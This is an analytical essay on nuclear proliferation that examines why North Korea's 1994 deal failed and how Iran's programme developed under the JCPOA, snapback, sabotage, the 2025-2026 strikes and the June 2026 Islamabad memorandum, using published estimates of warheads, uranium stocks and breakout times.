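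SIPRI estimates that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and material for at least 90 in all. President Trump said 57 that August. South Korea's defence minister said the usual range was 80 to 120, then explained that he was quoting a private institute (The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026)). A think tank estimated 150 (Jung's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025)). Much of the gap arises because some estimates count assembled warheads and others count the bombs North Korea could make with its material. The middle of VERTIC's range, about 2.2 tonnes of uranium, would make 88 bombs, and the plutonium would make about ten more, so a count of possible bombs should be near 100 even if North Korea has assembled only 60.

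### Did the United States break the bargain?

One explanation for North Korea's bomb is that the United States never kept its side of the deal, so North Korea had no reason to keep its own. The timing gives this some support, since the plutonium plants stood idle while the oil came and North Korea restarted its reactor about three months after the oil stopped. The promised reactors were also years late, and diplomatic relations had hardly begun.

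But North Korea was buying centrifuge technology while the oil was still arriving. It may have done so because it saw the deal failing, or it may never have meant to give up the bomb. American intelligence judged that North Korea had probably already made at least one weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), so the deal may have come too late to keep it unarmed. Payment could freeze the part of the programme that inspectors were watching, but it is unclear whether full payment would have ended the rest.

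### Did China and Russia limit the pressure?

Another explanation is that North Korea always had China's protection. It depended on China for most of its trade and nearly all its oil, so it had little to fear from American threats, as Miller's theory would predict. China dislikes North Korea's bomb because it strengthens American alliances in Asia, but China fears a collapse on its border more. China blocked action in 2003, when North Korea had only a few bombs' worth of plutonium, and accepted severe sanctions only in 2016 and 2017.

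The years when China did enforce the sanctions are the best test of whether they work. In 2018 Kim stopped testing, and at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019 he offered to close Yongbyon if the UN lifted most of the sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump refused because the offer left out other nuclear sites. The pressure may have led Kim to bargain over part of the programme. But he had also just finished his main series of tests, so a pause would have done the programme little harm.

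North Korea then restricted its own trade more harshly by closing its borders in 2020 to keep out Covid-19. Its trade with China fell from about $2.8 billion in 2019 to about $320 million in 2021, yet the government survived and kept developing missiles. Trade was not cut off completely, since Chinese crude oil probably continued to flow. Still, it is hard to believe that slightly stricter Chinese enforcement would have forced Kim to disarm.

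### Did the threat to Seoul rule out force?

Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. In 1994 American commanders expected a war to cause more than half a million military casualties in its first three months, most of them South Korean. By contrast, Syria did not retaliate in 2007 when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that North Korea had helped to build and that resembled the one at Yongbyon.

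The danger to Seoul explains well why nobody bombed Yongbyon while the plutonium plants were the whole programme. It is a weaker explanation after about 2003, because an air strike would have missed the separated plutonium and any hidden centrifuges. It doesn't explain why diplomacy failed, because it ruled out only bombing.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Pakistani records of when North Korea first ordered centrifuges would be the most useful new evidence. An order from 1995 or 1996, when the reactor timetable still looked achievable, would suggest that Pyongyang planned to cheat from the start, while one from 1999 would fit a government that had lost faith in the deal. American planning papers could show whether officials rejected an attack because of the danger to Seoul or because they did not know where the plutonium was.

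Oil reportedly stopped flowing through the pipeline from China to North Korea for three days in early 2003, and North Korea joined talks in Beijing that April. China described the stoppage as a technical fault. Chinese oil records could show whether other interruptions also preceded concessions. If they did, the case that China could have put more pressure on North Korea would be much stronger.

New talks could also provide evidence. Trump hinted again on 4 December 2026 that he might meet Kim (The Korea Herald's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026)). Kim had just returned from a state visit to Beijing, and neither government's account of his meeting with Xi Jinping mentioned denuclearisation. In Hanoi in 2019, when China was enforcing sanctions on North Korea, Kim offered to give up Yongbyon in return for sanctions relief. If he refuses the same exchange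 now, the most likely reasons are the support he has from Russia and China and an arsenal that has grown a good deal since then.

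## Can an inspected agreement hold a capable state? Iran, 2003 to 2025

North Korea's 1994 deal froze the plants that inspectors could watch, but North Korea bought centrifuges out of their sight. Iran's 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), went further by letting inspectors monitor the workshops where Iran made its centrifuges. Iran had already installed about 19,000 centrifuges by then. It kept to the agreement's main limits for more than three years, including a year after the United States left the agreement. By June 2025, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs.

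### The halt of 2003

Iran stopped organised work on a nuclear weapon in 2003, twelve years before the JCPOA. American intelligence agencies concluded this "with high confidence" in November 2007, although in 2005 they had judged Iran determined to build the bomb. They thought it had stopped mainly because of international pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed. A CIA study of the estimate also gives Henry Kissinger's explanation that the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 frightened Iran's leaders into caution. An exile group had revealed the enrichment site at Natanz only seven months before the invasion, so the timing fits both explanations.

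Many readers missed that the agencies' finding covered weapon design and secret enrichment, but not the declared plant at Natanz. The agencies expected the supply of enriched uranium to determine how soon Iran could have a bomb, and Iran was still working openly on enrichment.

IAEA (2015), the agency's final assessment of Iran's past weapons work, found that Iran had run computer models of a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009, after the halt, though the calculations were "incomplete and fragmented". Inspectors also suspected explosives tests at Parchin, a military site. They asked for access in February 2012 but took samples only in September 2015, after Iran had refurbished the main building and five others nearby had disappeared. The samples contradicted Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals for explosives there. The IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, nevertheless told its board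 that the weapons work had never gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and that he had no credible sign of any after 2009.

### The suspensions of 2003 and 2004

Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in October 2003. Iran continued some of the work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*, so the Europeans negotiated a stricter suspension in November 2004, with IAEA monitoring. Al-Monitor (2014) notes that Iran also stopped importing centrifuge parts. Its earlier imports suggest that it could not yet make everything itself.

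The talks that followed were about whether Iran could ever enrich again. The Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013* lists the offers. In March 2005 Iran proposed to limit its enrichment programme, accept continuous inspection and immediately turn all its enriched uranium into fuel rods. In August the Europeans offered guaranteed reactor fuel and wider cooperation. In return, Iran would promise never to leave the NPT and would give up making its own fuel, with a review of that commitment after ten years. Iran rejected this within days and went back to converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. It resumed enrichment in January 2006.

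Mousavian, who led Iran's negotiating team at the time, says France and Germany were ready to discuss the March offer but Britain blocked it because Washington would not accept any Iranian enrichment (*US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons*, Common Dreams, 2012). Fuel rods would not have made a weapon impossible, because a state can convert the uranium in fresh fuel back into gas. But the offer would have left Iran with a far smaller programme than the one the same governments accepted ten years later.

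### From 300 centrifuges to 19,000

In February 2007 Iran had two cascades of 164 centrifuges each at Natanz and had nearly finished two more, according to an RFE/RL chronology. JTA's *Iran halted work on a nuclear weapons program* put the number running by that November at 3,000. By 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000, roughly half of them in operation. The number of centrifuges grew nearly sixtyfold while the Security Council, which had ordered Iran to stop enriching in 2006, tightened its sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

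Nearly all of Iran's centrifuges were poor machines called IR-1s, Iran's version of the awkward Pakistani design. Each produced between 0.75 and 1 separative work unit a year, about the same as the simple West German machine of 1959. Iran had also developed a better centrifuge, the IR-2m, rated at five units a year, but had installed only about 1,000 of them. Controls may therefore have held back the quality of Iran's centrifuges for years after they stopped limiting the number.

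Iran still bought some equipment abroad. In 2015 a Chinese businessman, Sihai Cheng, pleaded guilty in Boston to helping send it hundreds of American-made pressure gauges of a kind that enrichment plants use. Having to buy such equipment abroad slowed or complicated the programme at most, since it kept growing.

As Iran's nuclear programme grew, the United States had to concede more to get a deal. In 2005 it wanted Iran to have no centrifuges. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), the Obama administration first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, and by early 2015 it was considering 4,000 to 6,500. Removing a given amount of uranium also achieved less as Iran's stock grew. In 2009 Iran agreed in principle to send out 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, about 80 percent of its stock, in return for fuel for a research reactor, but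 then delayed. When Brazil and Turkey revived the idea in 2010, Iran had more uranium and had begun enriching some of it to 20 percent, so the United States, France and Russia rejected the swap.

### What the JCPOA limited

Iran agreed to the JCPOA on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, and it took effect on 16 January 2016. The table gives the main terms from the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) and its nuclear annex, and when they would have ended.

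| Subject | Limit | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s, all at Natanz | January 2026 |
| Better centrifuges | Testing in small numbers, without collecting the product | January 2026, with some easing from mid-2024 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | January 2031 |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kilograms, weighed as gas | January 2031 |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material | January 2031 |
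| Separating plutonium | None | January 2031 |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | Inspectors count them and monitor production | January 2036 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Inspectors track all of it | January 2041 |
| Weapon design work | None | No end date |

Monitoring rotors and bellows was the part of the agreement best suited to a country that made its own centrifuges. Under *Annex 1 Nuclear-related commitments*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, which inspectors numbered and counted. Iran also had to declare the machines that formed the tubes and let inspectors monitor them continuously. Iran would therefore have needed a secret rotor factory to equip a secret enrichment plant, and a secret supply of uranium to feed the plant.

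If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. The parties then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it. A decision needed five of the eight votes, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held five, so Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection together. The total of 24 days was long enough to empty a small workshop, but much shorter than the three and a half years and more that inspectors had waited to take samples at Parchin.

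The deal also kept some control over imports. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the outline negotiators agreed on in April 2015, called for a "procurement channel" to review each sale of sensitive nuclear and dual-use goods to Iran. Iran could buy what it needed for permitted work, and any secret purchase became evidence of a violation. Montgomery's argument that controls expose buyers applies well here, because inspectors could compare what Iran bought with what it declared.

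In return, the Security Council ended its earlier sanctions and the EU lifted its sanctions on oil, banking and shipping. The United States stopped applying most of its nuclear-related sanctions but kept those over terrorism, human rights and missiles.

The clause for bringing back UN sanctions, known as "snapback", was written to get around the veto. If a party to the deal told the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking it, the council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. Without one, the old sanctions returned. Neither Russia nor China could prevent this, because a veto would only stop the relief from continuing. Iran had no similar way to punish the United States. It stated in the deal only that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments "in whole or in part".

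### From two or three months to a year

The limits were meant to lengthen breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The first three rows of the table are Heinonen's estimates for Iran's programme before the deal, from the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. The last row is the White House's figure for the deal.

| Situation | Estimated breakout time |
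|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1s, starting from natural uranium | Six to seven months |
| 9,000 IR-1s, using the stock of low-enriched uranium | Three months |
| 18,000 IR-1s, using the stock | Four to six weeks |
| 5,060 IR-1s and a stock of 300 kilograms | At least a year |

The stockpile mattered as much as the number of centrifuges. Making one bomb takes 4,800 units of enrichment work starting from natural uranium, but only about 1,350 starting from uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, if the waste is left at natural enrichment. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, enough for some eight bombs. The deal let it keep 300 kilograms, enough for less than a third of a bomb, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium.

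By the standard formula, that leaves about 3,900 units of work. 5,060 centrifuges would need a little over nine months at one unit a year each, or about twelve months at 0.75 units. The official figure of a year is therefore right only if the IR-1s perform near the lower end of their range or Iran would lose some months setting up. Heinonen doubted the figure during the talks. He calculated that 6,500 centrifuges with 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in seven to eight months.

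Even a nine-month breakout time would have made a large practical difference. Heinonen thought inspectors would notice an open violation within about two weeks but could need three months to confirm a concealed one, mostly to analyse samples. Iran could therefore finish a concealed two-month breakout before anyone was sure it was happening, while a nine-month breakout would give governments about six months to respond after confirmation.

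Breakout time doesn't include the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimated at several months or longer. The calculation also covers only known plants. FPRI objected that a nominal one-year breakout time means little if Iran has undeclared centrifuges, and the Arms Control Association noted that American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants than declared ones. Monitoring rotors and uranium mattered more for guarding against a secret plant than the limit of 5,060 centrifuges did.

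### Compliance, withdrawal and breaches

Iran had to make most of the required nuclear cuts before it got any sanctions relief. By January 2016 it had removed 98 percent of its enriched uranium, more than 13,000 centrifuges and the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016).

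IAEA inspectors reported quarter after quarter that Iran was within the limits on centrifuges, enrichment and uranium. Iran exceeded its heavy water allowance twice in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and sent the excess abroad. Critics objected that some of Iran's low-enriched uranium did not count towards the 300-kilogram limit, and Harvard's Belfer Center warned that breakout time would shrink if that amount grew. Both issues departed from the simplest reading of the deal, but the amounts were small compared with the 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium Iran had given up.

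President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for a year while it lost most of the oil sales and investment that it had accepted the limits to get. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) dates Iran's first step away from the deal to 8 May 2019.

Iran then broke the limits one at a time. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and 3.67 percent enrichment. That autumn it began using better centrifuges and restarted Fordow. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent in April, days after sabotage at Natanz. By spreading out the breaches, Iran could press the other parties to restore its benefits without giving them one clear moment to respond.

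The most serious loss was inspectors' ability to monitor centrifuge production. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and barred inspectors from the centrifuge workshops. Some IAEA cameras kept recording, but Iran held the footage, and it removed the cameras in June 2022. A state can later dilute uranium or dismantle a plant, but the IAEA says it can never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran made after June 2022.

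By 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges at its declared plants, including several more advanced models. It had nearly 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost fifty times the JCPOA limit when both are measured as uranium. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to 60 percent. Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT to have made uranium enriched to that level.

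One bomb takes about 44 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent if the plant leaves 20 percent uranium-235 in the waste, so the stock was enough for ten bombs. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor at the IAEA, gave the same figure but said this did not mean Iran had a bomb (Associated Press, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025). Even at one separative work unit a year each, 20,000 centrifuges could do the enrichment for the first bomb in about a day. Rearranging the cascades and feeding in the gas would take longer, but the warning time had still fallen from a year to days or weeks.

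### Snapback in September 2025

The snapback clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran* (2025). Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors do their work and dealt with its highly enriched uranium.

Iran made some effort to meet them. On 9 September its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and Grossi agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume after the June attacks. The Europeans thought the agreement was not enough because it set no dates for visiting the bombed sites. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports Araghchi's claim that Iran and France had also made progress on an extension but that Washington would not approve it.

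On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China failed to extend the relief by six months. A UN note in SunStar's *Iran sanctions reactivated* (2025) confirms that the sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. That was midnight GMT, so many reports correctly give the date as 28 September. The Institute for Science and International Security incorrectly gives October.

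The restored resolutions ban Iran from enriching uranium and from work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and reimpose an arms embargo and asset freezes (Nichols 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*). Russia and China say the Europeans had no right to use the snapback clause. Iran argues that the Europeans forfeited that right by failing to keep their side of the deal, and that they skipped the required dispute procedure, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, thirteen council members rejected its claim. Britain, France and Germany had a much better claim because they had never left.

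The clause worked as written, and the veto did not stop it. But it could not make Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered void, and it produced no Iranian concession on uranium. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, which was the inspectors' best chance of returning. The threat of restoring sanctions was also much weaker by then, because American sanctions had already cut most of Iran's trade with the West and two countries had bombed its nuclear sites.

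### A bad design or a broken promise?

The critics' main worry was what Iran could do once the limits expired. BICOM, a British group that promotes understanding of Israel, argued in April 2015 that breakout time could then fall virtually to zero. President Obama conceded much the same that month. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* examined when Iran could legally have both 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges. About 13,000 centrifuges with the IR-2m's rating would match that capacity.

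The White House replied that the Additional Protocol would be permanent, that inspectors would watch uranium production for 25 years, and that Iran would still be bound by the NPT. This answer was weaker than it seemed, because Iran dropped the Additional Protocol in 2021 along with its temporary commitments. Making the protocol permanent had not made it harder to abandon.

A better defence of the deal is that its expiry dates cannot explain its collapse. None of the main nuclear limits had expired when the United States left, or when Israel attacked seven years later. If everyone had kept the deal, Iran would have had 5,060 old centrifuges and 300 kilograms of uranium in June 2025, with nothing enriched above 3.67 percent. The limits on uranium would have lasted until 2031, so their expiry was still a future problem.

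Critics also complained that the deal left out missiles. The UN embargo on conventional arms was to end after five years and the missile restrictions after eight (CNN, 2015). Supporters answered that missiles are much less dangerous without nuclear warheads, and that the United States kept its own missile sanctions. A wider deal would also have been harder to reach. In February 2026 Washington asked Iran to limit its missiles and its support for armed groups as well as its enrichment, and the talks ended in war without an agreement (CFR's *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*). The failure of those talks doesn't show that Iran would have refused missile limits in 2015, when it had more to gain, but nobody has yet got it to accept them.

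The critics were right that Iran had not been honest about its past. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had done undeclared nuclear work at three sites. That work was part of its early-2000s programme, so it is evidence of concealment rather than of cheating on the JCPOA. The concealment still mattered, because inspectors who do not know what equipment and material a country once had cannot be sure they have found all of it.

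The American withdrawal best explains why the deal failed, since Iran kept to the limits for a year afterward. But it does not explain everything Iran did next. President Biden took office in January 2021 hoping to rejoin, and Iran started enriching to 60 percent the same month that talks on a return began. No Iranian power reactor needs uranium enriched to that level. Iran seems to have used it to bargain, and it also wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden could not give. The deal's designers had prepared carefully for Iranian cheating but hardly at all for an American exit, a design flaw its critics had not named.

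Iran is not known to have restarted its organised weapons programme in these years. PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from a Polish research institute, reports that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was satisfied with being able to build a bomb and expected that ability to deter its enemies. The halt began before the JCPOA and outlasted it, so the deal cannot be credited with it. It did, however, keep Iran further from a bomb in case its leaders changed their minds. By February 2025, CFR notes, American intelligence agencies had signs that a secret team was looking for a faster, cruder way to build one.

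Nobody can tell from three years of compliance whether Iran would have stayed restrained after 2031, because a government waiting for the limits to expire would have behaved the same way as one that had lost interest in the bomb. The most useful document would be the long-term enrichment plan that Iran gave the IAEA in confidence at the start of the deal. The Arms Control Association wrote that agreed limits would have held Iran's total enrichment capacity steady through the deal's thirteenth year, ending in January 2029. If the plan called for many more centrifuges after that than Iran needed to fuel its reactors, the critics' suspicion would look much stronger.

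## Can sabotage and force restore restraint? Iran

The JCPOA worked only as long as Iran consented to it, whereas sabotage and bombing don't require Iran's consent. The United States and Israel were sabotaging Iranian centrifuges years before the deal, and in June 2025 they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that inspectors knew were operating. There is no public evidence that Iran has enriched uranium since then. That does not yet amount to restraint, because Iran may have lost the ability to enrich.

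### Sabotage before 2025

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel built, according to officials who spoke to the New York Times in 2012. It took over the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz. One version drove the rotors far above their normal speed and then slowed them almost to a stop, while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. IAEA inspectors saw Iran remove about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

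Officials in the Obama administration thought the worm had delayed Iran's nuclear program by eighteen months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disagreed in 2013, pointing out that Iran soon replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Her view fits the inspectors' counts better. The officials may have meant that Iran would have expanded faster without the worm, but nobody can check that.

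Attackers killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work before 2003, in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel. There is no good estimate of how much these killings delayed the programme. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist, survived a car bomb in 2010 and was running Iran's atomic energy organisation within months.

The harm the attacks did is easier to trace. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent and an end to the Additional Protocol unless sanctions eased. Legislators were already working on the bill, so the killing probably hastened it more than it caused it. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, damaged the IAEA's cameras there. Iran suggested that the saboteurs had used the cameras, and later moved the work to Isfahan and then underground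 at Natanz. So sabotage helped push centrifuge production out of the inspectors' sight, which is a large part of why the later bombing is so hard to assess.

### What the bombs hit

Israel began a twelve-day campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025 and killed at least fourteen nuclear scientists. The United States joined on the night of 21 June and dropped fourteen of its largest bunker-busting bombs, twelve of them on Fordow. The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, mostly had non-nuclear targets. In March, however, the Arms Control Association reported that new strikes on Natanz seemed intended to block access to the plant. Israel also claimed to have hit a site near Tehran that could make a weapon component.

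| Site | Known damage | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pilot plant above ground | Destroyed on 13 June 2025 | Whether any 60 percent uranium survived |
| Natanz, main plant underground | Heavy damage in 2025, entrances hit in 2026 | How many centrifuges could run again |
| Fordow | Inoperable since June 2025 | Whether Iran moved uranium out beforehand |
| Isfahan, conversion and metal plants | Heavy damage in 2025 | Whether Iran has spare equipment elsewhere |
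| Isfahan, storage tunnels | Entrances hit in 2025 | How much uranium is inside |
| Isfahan, enrichment plant | None confirmed | Where it is and what it contains |
| Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz | None known | What Iran is building there |
| Centrifuge workshops | Known ones destroyed in 2025 | How many machines they had already made |

The most important unknown is what happened to the 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Nearly all of it was gas, stored in canisters about the size of a scuba tank. Iran had warned the IAEA that it would take "special measures" to protect its material if attacked, and on 16 June 2025 it said that it had done so. Iran made most of its 60 percent uranium at Fordow, which the United States did not attack until eight days after the first Israeli strikes, so Iran had time to move some.

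Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium was underground at Isfahan, enough for about five bombs. He was less specific about the rest. Some may be at Natanz or Fordow, intact or not, and some may be at a site Iran has never declared. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, reportedly told Congress that the Isfahan store was too deep for even the largest American conventional bomb. The United States hit the tunnel entrances instead. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran could still reach the uranium through a small opening, but were confident they would spot any attempt to remove it.

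President Trump talked of sending special forces to seize the uranium. The Arms Control Association says that might involve a large ground operation, possibly at several sites, to dig out canisters of toxic gas under fire. Even if the operation succeeded, Iran would still have uranium enriched to 5 and 20 percent, which it probably keeps in several places.

Iran declared the Isfahan enrichment plant, its fourth, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnel network as the uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), though one senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. Iran says Pickaxe Mountain will be a centrifuge assembly plant. The site may be deeper than Fordow, and construction there sped up between the two wars,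 according to JINSA's *MOUs Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal* (2026), a paper from a Washington institute that favours close military ties with Israel.

### Months or years?

Within about ten days of the 2025 strikes, American agencies gave three different estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked first assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at months. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, then said that Iran would need years to rebuild several main sites, and the Pentagon settled on one to two years. The table compares these estimates with the judgements of Albright's institute and of Grossi.

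| Source | Estimated setback | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A few months | Recovery, assuming that the uranium and many centrifuges survived |
| CIA director, June 2025 | Years | Rebuilding the main plants |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years | The programme as a whole |
| Institute for Science and International Security, June 2025 | "A long time" | A return to anything like the earlier capacity |
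| IAEA director general, June 2025 | Months | A few cascades enriching again |

Most of these estimates are compatible because they date different events. Iran could have a few cascades running long before it could replace more than 20,000 centrifuges. The evidence behind the estimates also differed. The leaked assessment was early, and the agency had low confidence in it, while Ratcliffe and the Pentagon spoke after Trump had declared the sites "obliterated". Albright's institute relied heavily on satellite images, which show craters and collapsed roofs more clearly than the inside of a mountain. Grossi knew what his inspectors had counted before the attack but had nobody there afterwards.

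The time Iran would need to enrich uranium for a bomb depends most on the material it starts with. Suppose Iran has hidden a single cascade of 164 of its better centrifuges, each producing five separative work units a year. Starting from natural uranium, the cascade would take almost six years to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Starting from uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, it would take about twenty months. Starting from the 60 percent uranium, it would take about four weeks.

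Such a cascade would be less than one percent of the centrifuges Iran had at its declared plants. An attack could therefore destroy 99 percent of the machines and still leave Iran a short route to bomb material, if it can get at the uranium. The loss of the Isfahan metal plant, which Albright stressed, is the best reason to think the attacks delayed a finished bomb by more than they delayed the uranium for one.

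The 2026 war added little to the setback. Citing a Reuters report on American intelligence, the Arms Control Association wrote in *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) that the new attacks had not fundamentally changed the state of the programme. The first campaign had already hit the plants that inspectors had visited and described for years. The rest of the programme was too deep to bomb or in places that nobody outside Iran could identify. Bolton's plan to bomb again whenever necessary faces both problems.

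### What inspectors can still see

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a new law. Inspectors have not entered a bombed site since, though they have visited some undamaged ones, such as the Bushehr power reactor. The United States, speaking for four Western governments, told the IAEA's board that Iran had allowed no inspections anywhere in the three months before the board's September 2026 meeting (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). In the following quarter inspectors visited only Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Bushehr runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia, so inspectors can learn nothing there about Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent.

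In its confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA singled out the Isfahan enrichment plant. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and was "increasingly concerned" that Iran would not let inspectors in or show them the design, Reuters reported. In February the agency had called its lack of access to the enriched uranium a matter of proliferation concern, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*, but by November it called the concern "serious".

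At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said inspectors had long been ready to return. Iran asked whether an immediate inspection could be anything but "an attempt to gather intelligence for a renewed attack", according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

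Iran's fear is reasonable. The IAEA reports to a board that includes the United States, which has been at war with Iran for most of 2026. Iran's other argument, that the damage makes safe access impossible, is weaker because the IAEA sees no technical obstacle. The damage also doesn't explain why Iran has not sent a written account of its uranium, though Iran might be withholding one to hide the uranium from bombers.

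On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, the IAEA board first found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, over questions that Iran had left unanswered for more than six years. Iran also blames the attacks for this finding, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks explain only why inspectors lost access afterwards.

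At five meetings from June 2025 to June 2026, the board put off reporting this finding to the UN Security Council, hoping that Iran would cooperate. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger) with eight abstentions. It was the first such report on Iran in twenty years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The earlier one, in 2006, led to years of sanctions. This one will probably lead to nothing, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out, because Russia and China can veto any new measure. The old UN sanctions had returned through snapback a year before.

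Those restored resolutions also order Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran may well have stopped, since its known enrichment plants are in ruins. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the same four governments regretted that the IAEA could not check whether it had.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Iran signed the Islamabad memorandum on 18 June 2026, with Pakistan as mediator. It was supposed to end the fighting at once and open sixty days of talks, extendable by agreement between the two sides. Xinhua's *US-Iran talks postponed as key rifts unresolved* (2026) reported that the first round, planned for 19 June in Switzerland, was postponed.

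In the memorandum, Iran reaffirmed that it would not obtain or develop nuclear weapons. Both sides also accepted a new principle, that they would settle what happens to the enriched uranium, with dilution inside Iran as the minimum, according to the text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding*. The IAEA would supervise. The memorandum left enrichment itself to the final deal, along with an end to American and UN sanctions on an agreed schedule.

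Diluting all 440 kilograms to 5 percent would take about 5.6 tonnes of natural uranium and leave about 6 tonnes of reactor-grade material. Dilution would remove the four-week route described above, but critics wanted Iran to export the uranium instead. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* objects that Iran would receive the economic benefits without having to export a stock that could fuel ten to fifteen weapons after further enrichment. Exporting the uranium would be safer, because dilution is reversible and nobody knows how many centrifuges Iran has left.

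American officials said that Iran had agreed to let inspectors see its whole programme. The 2026 memorandum contained no such commitment, as Nephew notes, and Iran denied that the subject had even come up. The memorandum therefore did nothing immediate to restore knowledge of where the uranium was, which was the biggest loss from the strikes. By contrast, the interim deal of 2013, which preceded the JCPOA, had set out in detail how Iran would dilute its most enriched uranium and what inspectors would see.

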